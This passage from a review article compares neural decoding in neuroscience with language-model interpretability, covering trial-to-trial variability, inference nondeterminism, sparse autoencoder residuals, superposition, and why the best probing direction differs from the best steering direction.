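Correlations seem to impair discrimination in some other areas. Smith and Parker (2021), in *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, recorded from V1 and V4 while two monkeys looked for which of four patches of dots changed depth. Within each area, neurons with similar depth preferences shared more variability over 20 to 30 milliseconds, which reduces information about depth. Changes in these correlations just before the patch changed were related to the monkeys' accuracy, and Smith and Parker conclude that the fast correlations make discrimination worse. The results from mice and monkeys are compatible if sensory areas benefit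 most from detailed information and later areas benefit more from agreement between neurons, but the experiments also differ in species, task and timescale.

### What predicts a zebrafish's turn

Neural activity can carry nearly perfect information about a stimulus while the animal's behaviour remains unpredictable. In *Whole-brain neural substrates of behavioral variability in the larval zebrafish*, Manley and Vaziri (2024) imaged an average of about 16,500 neurons across the brain of each larval zebrafish. The fish's head was fixed but its tail could move. Dots of different sizes moved to its left or right. Zebrafish larvae usually turn towards small dots, which resemble prey, and away from large ones, which resemble predators. However, the same dot often produced different responses on different trials.

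A decoder identified the stimulus from a single trial with 94% accuracy. To see why variability interfered so little with decoding, Manley and Vaziri compared the decoder's weights with the directions along which the responses varied between repeats. The direction with the most variance contained up to half of the trial-to-trial total. This direction and the others with high variance were nearly perpendicular to the decoder's weights, which overlapped only with low-variance directions. Many individual neurons contributed to both the decoder and the variability, so the separation appeared only in the population as a whole.

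The activity that identified the stimulus did not predict which way the fish would turn on a given trial. Other patterns of activity, spread across the brain, predicted the direction of the turn with about 77% accuracy, even before the dot appeared. Accuracy rose to about 90% as activity increased in the last second before the movement. The same patterns correctly predicted the direction of about 70% of the turns that the fish made without any stimulus. Manley and Vaziri therefore attribute part of the variation in behaviour to a slowly changing preference for one side, which combines with what the fish sees.

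Both halves of this result call for caution. The dots ranged from 1° to 40° across, so telling them apart was much easier than the fine discriminations used to study information limits. Variability that hardly affects the choice between a small dot and a large one could still matter for two dots of nearly equal size. The activity before the stimulus might cause the fish's preference for one side, or it might be left over from the fish's last turn, since fluorescence from active neurons fades slowly and fish tend to make several turns in the same direction.

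### Stimulating and silencing neurons

Researchers have to change neural activity to show that it affects behaviour, much as they remove a component of a language model to see how the output changes. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome passed small electric currents into clusters of MT neurons that preferred the same direction of motion. Macke and Nienborg explain that the stimulation biased the monkeys' choices towards that direction. Since the experimenters controlled the current, neither feedback nor a shared cause could have produced this effect.

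The experiment shows that extra activity in MT can change a decision, but not that the much smaller natural fluctuations Britten and colleagues studied do so. The current makes many neurons fire together. It can also activate areas connected to MT, and those areas may read out the artificial activity differently from ordinary responses.

Stimulation can also reveal errors in weights inferred from choice-related activity. Some neurons in MST, an area near MT that responds to the visual motion an animal sees as it moves, fire more before the monkey chooses the direction opposite to their visual preference. One model explained this by assuming that the readout uses these neurons according to the direction they prefer for signals from the sense of balance. Macke and Nienborg describe a later experiment in which researchers stimulated such sites while monkeys judged their direction of travel from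 visual motion. The stimulation pushed choices toward the direction the neurons prefer visually, opposite to what their choice-related activity suggested. If the stimulation affected the same kind of neurons that were recorded, the model had the wrong readout.

Silencing neurons tests whether an animal needs them. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which many researchers thought accumulated evidence for decisions about motion. While two monkeys judged the direction of motion, activity in LIP rose or fell gradually, more steeply when the motion was stronger. The average choice probability was 0.70 in LIP but only 0.54 in MT.

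The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and used electrodes to confirm that it had worked.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
| Reduction in sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

With MT silenced, the monkeys' performance recovered when the dots were shown in a part of the visual field that the drug did not affect, so the drug had not simply made them less alert. In another task, the monkeys could freely choose between two remembered targets, and silencing LIP made them choose the one on the affected side less often. The drug therefore had an effect in LIP, but the monkeys could judge motion almost as well without the silenced part of LIP.

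LIP may still contribute when it is working normally, because another area that already carried the same information could have taken over as soon as LIP was silenced. Katz and colleagues found no sign of gradual compensation within or across sessions. They also placed both targets on the side of space that the silenced LIP represents, to reduce any help from the other half of the brain, and performance again did not clearly change.

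Silencing an area can leave performance unchanged even when the readout gives that area substantial weight. Suppose two areas provide independent estimates of the stimulus, one with an error variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 3, and the readout takes their plain average. The variance of the average is (1 + 3)/4 = 1. If an experimenter silences the noisier area and the readout relies on the other alone, the variance is still 1, so performance stays the same. Yet before silencing, the noisier area had half the weight, and its estimate correlated more strongly with the final estimate than the better area's did (0.87 compared with 0.5).

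*Inferring decoding strategies* applies a more general version of this reasoning to monkeys that judged whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) had larger choice correlations than neurons in part of MST, but silencing that part of MST impaired the monkeys' judgements and silencing VIP did not. The choice correlations in VIP were about twice what an optimal readout would produce. Depending on the noise the areas share, the results fit a readout that gives VIP either too much weight or too little. Measuring choice correlations in one area while the other is silenced could distinguish these possibilities.

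A large effect of silencing can also be misleading. In 2015, Otchy and colleagues found that suddenly silencing Nif, a brain area in songbirds, severely disrupted the birds' learned songs. When they permanently destroyed Nif instead, the songs recovered within days. They traced the disruption to HVC, an area that controls song and receives input from Nif. Losing that input disturbed HVC's activity, which returned to normal as the songs recovered.

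The initial disruption therefore shows that the song depended on HVC receiving its usual input, not that Nif generated the song. The recovery does not prove that Nif had no role in the intact bird, because the brain may have adjusted to the loss. This kind of disruption could make an area such as MT seem more important than it is, but it could not explain why silencing LIP had so little effect.

In 2016, Li and colleagues recorded from the premotor cortex of mice that had to remember briefly whether to lick left or right, and used light to silence the area on one side of the brain. When the light went off, activity on that side quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. It did not recover this way after they silenced both sides, so the intact side must normally supply the missing information.

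So a correct lick after one-sided silencing does not show that the silenced side is irrelevant to planning. But restored activity cannot fully explain the LIP result, because muscimol kept the neurons silent while the monkeys made their decisions. Some other area would have had to support those decisions without LIP.

Silencing an area removes both its signal and its variability, so it cannot test whether correlations help the readout. Newer methods use patterned light to activate chosen neurons at chosen times. In one experiment, mice learned to report when the light had activated about 30 neurons in the olfactory bulb, the first stage of smell processing. Synchronous activity had a larger effect on the mice's reports, even when each neuron fired a similar amount. This is direct evidence that the relative timing of neurons' firing can affect behaviour. But the experiment used no odour, so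 it could not measure whether the benefit of synchrony outweighs a loss of sensory information. Testing that would require changing how correlated the neurons' activity is during a real stimulus while keeping the total information about the stimulus the same.

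## What counts as variability in a language model

A language model produces almost the same activations each time it runs the same text, because the text and the weights, which are fixed after training, determine every activation. In the equation r = f(s) + ε, ε is nearly zero for every unit when the same text is repeated. Variability must therefore come mainly from changes to the text, the training or the method of analysis.

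### Rounding errors and other users' requests

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

The order of addition changes because a server processes several users' requests together, in a batch, and the fastest way to add the numbers depends on the size of the batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives this explanation, as does *LLM-42* (2026). Researchers often blame parallel hardware instead. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, for example, attribute the differences to the scheduling of parallel calculations. *Defeating Nondeterminism* rejects that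 explanation and shows that a graphics chip can repeat a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical results. The server's output is fully determined by all the requests it receives, but each user sees only one of them. For that user, the other requests are an unmeasured variable, much as arousal is for an experimenter who records only the stimulus.

Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a large Qwen model that always chose the most probable next token. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a test with a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

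Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. After such a switch, the rest of the text can be completely different. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with a 32-bit format. Most of the other standard deviations in the 16-bit format were about 1 or 2 points.

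### Random choice of tokens

Most chatbots choose each token by sampling, which means drawing it at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose each step has two possible tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Two runs that have matched so far will choose the same next token with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The chance that two runs match for the first 20 tokens is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%.

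When a language model runs twice on the same prompt, the activations that produce the first token's probabilities are the same in both runs. The activations differ only after the runs draw different tokens, because each token becomes part of the input for the next step. Running one of the sampled texts through the model again reproduces the same activations, apart from rounding. The random draw is therefore more like an experimenter choosing the next picture at random than a neuron responding differently to the same picture.

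### Substitutes for repeated trials

Since repeating an input adds almost nothing, researchers vary something else.

| What varies | What stays the same | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a request (paraphrases) | Its meaning and the model | Whether a result depends on one particular phrasing |
| The surrounding text (context) | The word or question of interest and the model | Whether the model treats that word or question the same way elsewhere |
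| The sampled continuation | The prompt and the model | How often the model gives each answer to that prompt |
| The training seed, which sets the random choices made in training | The data and the training method | Whether a result holds for the method in general or for one trained network |

*The Illusion of Robustness* varied the context by adding irrelevant text to exam questions, and *What Will Post-Training Fix?* compared training runs. The resulting variances measure different things, so a small variance of one kind is little evidence about the others. For example, a model can give the same answer to a prompt every time and still change its answer when the prompt is reworded.

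When the substitute is a set of different texts that share a label, as it usually is for probes, the variation within the set depends on which label the researcher chooses. Suppose a unit has these activations for four sentences:

| | Present tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | 6 | 12 |
| Plural subject | 8 | 14 |

The activations have a total variance of 10. Grouping the sentences by grammatical number gives averages of 9 and 11 and a variance of 9 within each group, so 10% of the total variance counts as signal. Grouping them by tense gives averages of 7 and 13 and a variance of 1 within each group, so 90% counts as signal. The model, the sentences and the activations are the same in both cases. The model computed every value from its sentence, so none of the variation is random, and calling the variation within a group "noise" only means that it is irrelevant to the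 researcher's question. Some methods for fitting probes use this within-group variation to choose a direction.

### Does the neuroscience problem disappear?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether ε, the variability between repeats, is random, reflects unmeasured behaviour or comes from inference. There is a strong argument that this dispute doesn't arise in a language model. When a model runs the same text and adds the numbers in the same order, ε is zero. The researcher can record every unit, so no hidden signal can come from an unrecorded region. If two texts produce different activations, the researcher can change one word at a time until the difference disappears. The dispute over information limits has no direct equivalent either, because without variability between repeats, a decoder could detect any change in the activations larger than the rounding error. The covariance matrix Σ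 matters only when the researcher chooses a set of texts, and a different set would give a different Σ.

But a researcher who knows that the text caused a difference may still not know which property of the text caused it. A sentence has a length, a topic, a tone and many other properties, and a study usually labels only one or two. The unlabeled properties can act like the mouse's unrecorded movements. If the plural sentences in a dataset also tend to be longer, a probe for grammatical number may respond partly to length, and collecting more sentences of the same kind will not correct this. Small samples also cause the same problems as in neuroscience. A layer with 4,096 units has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, and a researcher may have only a few thousand texts to estimate them from.

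Repeated runs of a language model contain no unexplained variability, but a study can still mistake an unmeasured property for noise or for the property it meant to study. The main advantage of working with a model is that this mistake is easier to correct, because writing sentences in which length and number vary separately is much easier than holding a mouse's arousal constant.

### Five ways to ask for a count

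*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, had to count how many times the word "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. The model always chose the most probable token, and ten runs of the prompt all gave the same wrong answer, 14, so the answer had no variability across repeated trials.

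Venkatesh then reworded the instruction in four ways and read an intermediate state of the model with a method called the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's final step to the activation at an earlier layer, to see which token would score highest if the model stopped there. The table shows the number that scored highest just before and just after layer 26 of 28.

| Wording | Before layer 26 | After layer 26 | Final answer |
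|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The five answers average exactly 10, the correct count, although three of them are wrong. Treating the differences between paraphrases as noise and averaging the answers would make the model look accurate.

The intermediate state does not explain the errors either. A state of 10 came before both a wrong answer and a right one, and so did a state of 8. The last few layers are deterministic, but they might look random to a researcher who recorded only this number. The activation contains thousands of values, and two activations can favour the same number while differing in many other ways. Even the complete activation at the last token would leave something out, because attention in the remaining layers can still bring in information from earlier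 tokens, which differ between the paraphrases.

Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the correct count but then overwrites it. Linear probes recovered the number of repeated words almost perfectly in most layers, and a perceptron near the end of the network pushed the answer towards 14. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, the same perceptron pushed towards the correct answer, and the model counted correctly. Replacing the perceptron's output with its average on other prompts changed the answer from 14 to 11, so the perceptron affects the error but is not its only cause.

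The evidence that the model represents the count is weaker than the probes' accuracy suggests. The probes were trained on only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repeated words. Prompts with more repeated words are also longer, so the probes may have measured length instead of the count. Lists of the same length with different numbers of apples would separate these explanations. The paraphrase results use one prompt per wording, so they show that the same number can precede different answers but not how often this happens.

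### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers also have to decide what to call noise when they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They hope that each direction, called a feature, stands for one recognisable concept. The sum never matches the activation exactly, so

activation = reconstruction + residual.

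Like ε, the residual includes everything the description leaves out. It may contain features the autoencoder has not learned, or structure that a sum of a few features cannot capture.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regression to predict an autoencoder's residual, the part of an activation it fails to reconstruct, from the activation. They fitted the regression to 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted about half of the residual, ranging from 15% to 72% across autoencoders, and 70% to 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length. Both values would have been near zero if the residual were random noise unrelated to the activation.

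Engels and colleagues then divided the residual into a part that the regression could predict and a nonlinear part that it could not. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries reduced the predictable part, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same. New autoencoders trained on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54% in the predictable part, and the features from the nonlinear part were harder to interpret. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part. Leaving out either part made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both parts affect what the model does.

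Later work confirms that some of the residual consists of features that autoencoders could have found. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders only on clinical text, which left smaller residuals than general-purpose autoencoders did, and more of what remained was nonlinear. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which a real feature can stay in the residual permanently. Likely examples are features for whitespace in code, which an autoencoder trained on web pages missed.

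Researchers can also dismiss features as noise after an autoencoder has found them. Some features are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, far more often than the method is designed to produce, and researchers suspected that they were accidents of the autoencoder's training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed these features' directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on the result. It learned almost no features of this kind, so the original ones came from the activations rather than from the training. Some tracked a token's position in the text, and others tracked how uncertain the model's next-token prediction was.

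The nonlinear part may reflect the shape of the model's representations. The days of the week, for example, could lie on a circle. If only one feature can be active at a time, eight directions spaced evenly around the circle leave an error of up to 38% of its radius, and 16 leave up to 20%. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) studied 844 autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma models. The geometry of a layer's activations predicted how quickly the reconstruction improved as the dictionary grew. In simulations, the number of dimensions mainly determined the rate of improvement, and the curvature determined the error left at the largest size. This fits the idea that curvature produces the nonlinear part, but the circle example shows that an error from curvature can keep shrinking as the dictionary grows.

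Curved concepts could also fill so much of the dictionary that it has no room for rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers this less likely, because in its more realistic simulations extra features soon stopped improving the reconstruction of a curved concept.

An autoencoder can leave a small residual without having found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. One common type reconstructed the data well but recovered only three of the features, although another type recovered nearly all. When some features were much more common than others, the best type recovered 43% and missed most of the rare ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that autoencoders can also reconstruct a curved concept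 accurately while splitting it into many separate features.

The size of the residual can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that in many models a single direction contains most of the variance. If that direction contains 99% of the variance, and an autoencoder reproduces it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance, the autoencoder still explains 99.67% of the total. For one Qwen model, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

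The same direction makes autoencoders unstable across training seeds, because many different sets of features can reproduce it equally well. On average, 47 of an autoencoder's 50 most important features had no close match in another autoencoder trained on the same activations with a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features had a close match in the affected models. The language model didn't change between seeds, so this variability came from the autoencoders used to study it.

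Researchers who ignore the residual can also misjudge the effect of an experiment. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), researchers changed a model's activations and then tried to reproduce the effect on its output from the features in later layers. The result was wrong when they used the exact new value of every feature but kept the old residual. Updating the residual too made the result correct to within rounding error. The residual is therefore noise only in the sense that researchers have not yet described it. Some of it consists of features they have not found, and it is still unclear how much of the rest comes from curvature.

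### Interference between features

Even with a complete list of a model's features, it would be hard to read each one separately. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of the features' directions must then overlap, so a readout of one feature also picks up others. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.2, a feature with a value of 10 adds 2 to the readout of the other. This interference looks like noise to someone who studies only one feature, but it is determined by the values of the other features and the angles between their directions and that feature's own.

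In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the angles between feature directions are accidents of training. If they are, two unrelated concepts that overlap in one model would have no particular reason to overlap in another. The researchers looked for pairs of features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. Steering a model along one feature, by adding its direction to the activations, made words associated with the other more likely, and the effect was stronger when the directions overlapped more. Patterns of interference shared by the two small models also predicted changes in the outputs of much larger Llama and Gemma models.

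Gong and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and concluded that superposition is not random. The transfer between models is good evidence that interference does not depend only on the chance details of one training run. It is less clear that the concepts are unrelated. The researchers judged this by comparing short descriptions of the features written by another language model, and these descriptions could miss a connection that exists in the training text. Models trained on similar text might all learn such a connection. The researchers found less obvious relations between some of the concepts, but these explained only a minority of the cases.

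### Noise that researchers add themselves

Researchers can also create real trial-to-trial variability by adding noise to a model's activations. They then know exactly what the noise is, which is never true of a recording from a brain. In 2026, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models can recognise such noise in their own activations (*Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*). They gave each of four models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one of them, and asked the model which one it was. They used either dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero and scales up the rest, or Gaussian noise, which adds random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution.

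With strong enough disturbances, all four models were right at least about 80% of the time, and the two Qwen models were always right. To check whether the noise just made the models choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question, the researchers asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about dogs. Over a range of disturbances that the models could detect, they answered more than 95% of these questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected if they had always chosen the disturbed sentence.

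Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B showed signs of this ability, and it strongly tended to answer "dropout". At the highest strengths tested, it was right on 99.2% of dropout trials but only 15.5% of noise trials, an average of about 57%, which is not far above chance. When the researchers called the two types "masking" and "jitter" instead, it recognised the noise on 89.6% of trials. Unrelated labels, such as "rotation" and "permutation", did not raise its accuracy in this way, so the words' meanings seem to have mattered.

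Finding the disturbed sentence does not require anything like self-awareness, because a network could learn to respond to unusual activations without representing how they arose. But the experiment does show that even deliberately random noise can carry information. The models could mostly ignore the disturbance when the question was about dogs, but it was the signal they needed when asked which sentence the researchers had disturbed.

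## Which direction detects a concept, and which one changes it?

Researchers use directions in a language model's activations to detect a property of a text, such as a positive tone (probing), and to change what the model writes (steering). The mathematics of neural decoding gives a reason to expect that the best direction for probing will often be a poor one for steering, though many researchers use the same direction for both.

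### A unit that only cancels variation

Suppose a researcher has two classes of text, positive and negative reviews, with average activations μ₁ and μ₀. The mean difference is Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. Suppose also that the activations vary within each class with the same covariance matrix Σ. A probe with weights w gives each text a score, and its separation, d′, is the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class:

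d′² = (wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

This is the formula for the precision of a neural decoder, with the mean difference Δμ in place of the signal direction f′ and the within-class covariance Σ in place of trial-to-trial variability. The best weights therefore have the same form as before, w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, a direction statisticians call the Fisher discriminant. Its squared separation, ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ, corresponds to linear Fisher information.

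Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 is higher by 1 on average in positive reviews than in negative ones, and unit 2 has the same average in both, so Δμ = (1, 0). Each unit has a variance of 1 within a class, and the two correlate at 0.8. A probe that reads only unit 1 has a d′ of 1. The best weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). With these weights, the average score still differs by 1 between the classes, but its variance within a class falls to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The standard deviation is then 0.6, so d′ rises to 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. If the activations are bell-shaped and the threshold lies halfway between the classes, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. Unit 2's weight is almost as large in magnitude as unit 1's, although unit 2 carries no information about the reviews by itself.

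Steering with these weights would lower unit 2 by 0.8 for every 1 it added to unit 1, even though unit 2 is not lower in positive reviews. The two units usually rise and fall together, so steering would also produce a combination of values that rarely occurs in real text. The probe's score would not help detect the problem, because for a steering vector of a given length, the score rises most when the vector points along the probe's weights, whatever happens to the model's output.

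### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they mapped decoder weights and took large weights to mark where the brain processes a stimulus. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place. In one of their examples, the average of one measurement channel differs between two conditions and the average of a second does not. The first channel correlates with the condition at 0.83 and the second at 0.04. The best decoder gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output correlates with the condition at 0.92.

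Haufe and colleagues call the decoder's weights a filter, because they extract the signal and suppress everything else. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. To get the pattern, a researcher multiplies the filter w by Σₓ, the covariance matrix of all the data. Each entry of the result, Σₓw, is the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output. In the two-unit example, the output is h₁ − 0.8h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the units' activations. Its covariance with unit 2 is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), the mean difference. Choice correlations depend on the same kind of product, which is why the neuron in the earlier example that only cancelled noise had a choice correlation of zero.

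Neuroscientists now use this correction routinely. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) applied the same idea to artificial networks, pointing out that the unwanted variation largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that when the label has two values, the pattern is the difference between the class averages. A researcher with two labelled sets of texts can therefore get the pattern by subtracting one average from the other, without fitting a probe.

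The filter and the pattern would point the same way if activations varied equally in every direction within each class (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*). Real activations do not generally meet this condition. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*) trained probes on two language models and report that the probes' weights did not generally point along the difference between the classes.

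A pattern still describes only an association. Like a probe, it can reflect an unlabelled property that correlates with the label, such as text length.

### A covariance that depends on the texts

A neuroscientist estimates Σ from repeats of one stimulus, but for a language model, Σ depends on the texts the researcher chose. A probe's weights therefore depend partly on the dataset. Suppose another set of reviews had the same mean difference, but the two units correlated at −0.5 instead of 0.8. The best weights would then be (1, 0.5) instead of (1, −0.8), so unit 2's weight would change sign even though the model had not changed.

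The covariance is also hard to estimate. With 1,000 texts in two classes, the departures from the class averages span at most 998 directions. In a layer with 4,096 units, the estimated variance is therefore zero along at least 3,098 directions. The estimated Σ is singular, meaning it has no inverse, so the formula Σ⁻¹Δμ cannot be used. Weights entirely within the zero-variance directions give all the training texts in a class the same score. A probe with such weights can look perfect on those texts, but new texts will vary along these directions. Neural recordings with too few trials have a similar problem.

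The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to the variance in every direction before inverting the matrix:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w depends strongly on the estimated covariance. When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and w points along the mean difference. In the two-unit example, where the covariance is known exactly, the directions are as follows.

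| λ | Direction | d′ | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 1.67 | 0.78 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 1.39 | 0.93 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| No limit | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

When the covariance is estimated from too few texts, the best probe usually has λ above zero, because some of the fine structure in the estimate is due to chance.

### Probing and steering in three language models

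In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this whole range of directions for both purposes. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The texts for one concept, truthfulness, were questions followed by true or false answers. The texts for the other, sentiment, were positive and negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. For each model and concept, they computed the mean difference and 13 directions with different values of λ.

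They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. A probe no better than chance scores 0.5. To score steering, they added the direction to the activations and measured the change in the model's output probabilities. For truthfulness, they measured how much the probability of the true answer rose relative to that of the most probable false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the odds of positive words such as "great" against negative ones such as "terrible".

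A stronger push changes the output more in every respect, so a direction could appear to change a concept best only because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each push changed the model's predictions after 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. They then compared the directions at strengths that changed these predictions by the same small amount.

The best probes used λ between τ and 3τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension, and had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was a much worse probe, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, which gives directions much closer to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model, for a total of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering direction was nearer the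 mean difference than the best probe was. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where steering along the mean difference had almost no effect on truthfulness. The 60 combinations share models, texts and neighbouring layers, so they provide much less evidence than 60 independent experiments would.

Most of the result follows if only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affects the concept. Directions near the best probe had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed a push along them to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference. A push 1.3 times as strong along a direction with a cosine of 0.3 should then have 0.3 × 1.3, or 39%, of the mean difference's effect. Across the 14 directions, such predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or above in every model and for both concepts.

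However, the calculation predicted too small an effect for most of Gemma's directions, and for the intermediate directions that changed sentiment in Llama and Qwen. Other parts of those directions must also affect the output, so the mean difference is not always the best steering direction.

### How stable is the best steering direction?

The exact optimum depended heavily on the texts. In the original sentiment experiment, the probe used the first 120 words of a review, but steering used the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". In the original truthfulness experiment, the steering prompt included an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a second version with matching texts for probing and steering. They chose the intermediate direction on one set of held-out texts and tested it on another. The table gives each direction's steering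 effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect, for Llama, Qwen and Gemma in that order.

| Concept and texts | λ = τ | Best intermediate direction |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, original | 0.21, 0.25, 0.64 | 1.01, 1.10, 1.07 |
| Truthfulness, matched | 0.29, 0.19, 1.30 | 1.04, 1.08, 1.87 |
| Sentiment, original | 0.76, 0.79, 1.00 | 1.31, 1.56, 1.27 |
| Sentiment, matched | 0.22, 0.34, 0.54 | 1.03, 1.31, 0.99 |

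In the original sentiment experiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best sentiment probe in Llama also shifted, from 3τ to 32τ. Gemma's large gain for truthfulness (1.87) was measured against a weak direction, because removing the instruction had cut the effect of the mean difference by about two thirds. In all 12 combinations of row and model, the best direction for steering was still nearer the mean difference than the best direction for probing.

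The steering method matters too. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating the activation towards a direction, which changes where it points but not its length. Rotation could reach the required side effect in only four of the six combinations of model and concept. In those four, the best directions for steering were again nearer the mean difference, but an intermediate direction now beat the mean difference on truthfulness by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. Part of that gain may be artificial, because the rotation was stronger for some activations than for others, and for intermediate directions it was stronger on the test questions than on the neutral sentences used to measure side effects.

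For a third concept, the best probe's direction steered the models almost as well as the mean difference did. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 factual questions, looked for a direction that represented "unknown", the lack of a correct answer, and steered the models towards it. Among wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again, steering along the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best probe's direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, and random directions with the same side effect raised it by only 7, 9 and 1. The probe for this concept had a λ of up to 32τ, so it was closer to the mean difference than the truthfulness probes were.

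All these probes came from the formula with λ. Many researchers instead train probes by logistic regression, which finds the same direction when the classes are bell-shaped with equal covariance and there are enough examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, logistic regression can find a different direction, so the percentages may not apply to probes trained this way.

### Moving a direction to another model

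Two models' activations have different numbers of units, so a direction from one cannot be used directly in the other. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models on neutral text, without concept labels, and used different maps for steering and probing. A steering direction is a change in the activation, so they mapped it from model A to model B. A probe scores activations, so to use A's probe on B, they in effect mapped B's activations into A's space and applied the probe there.

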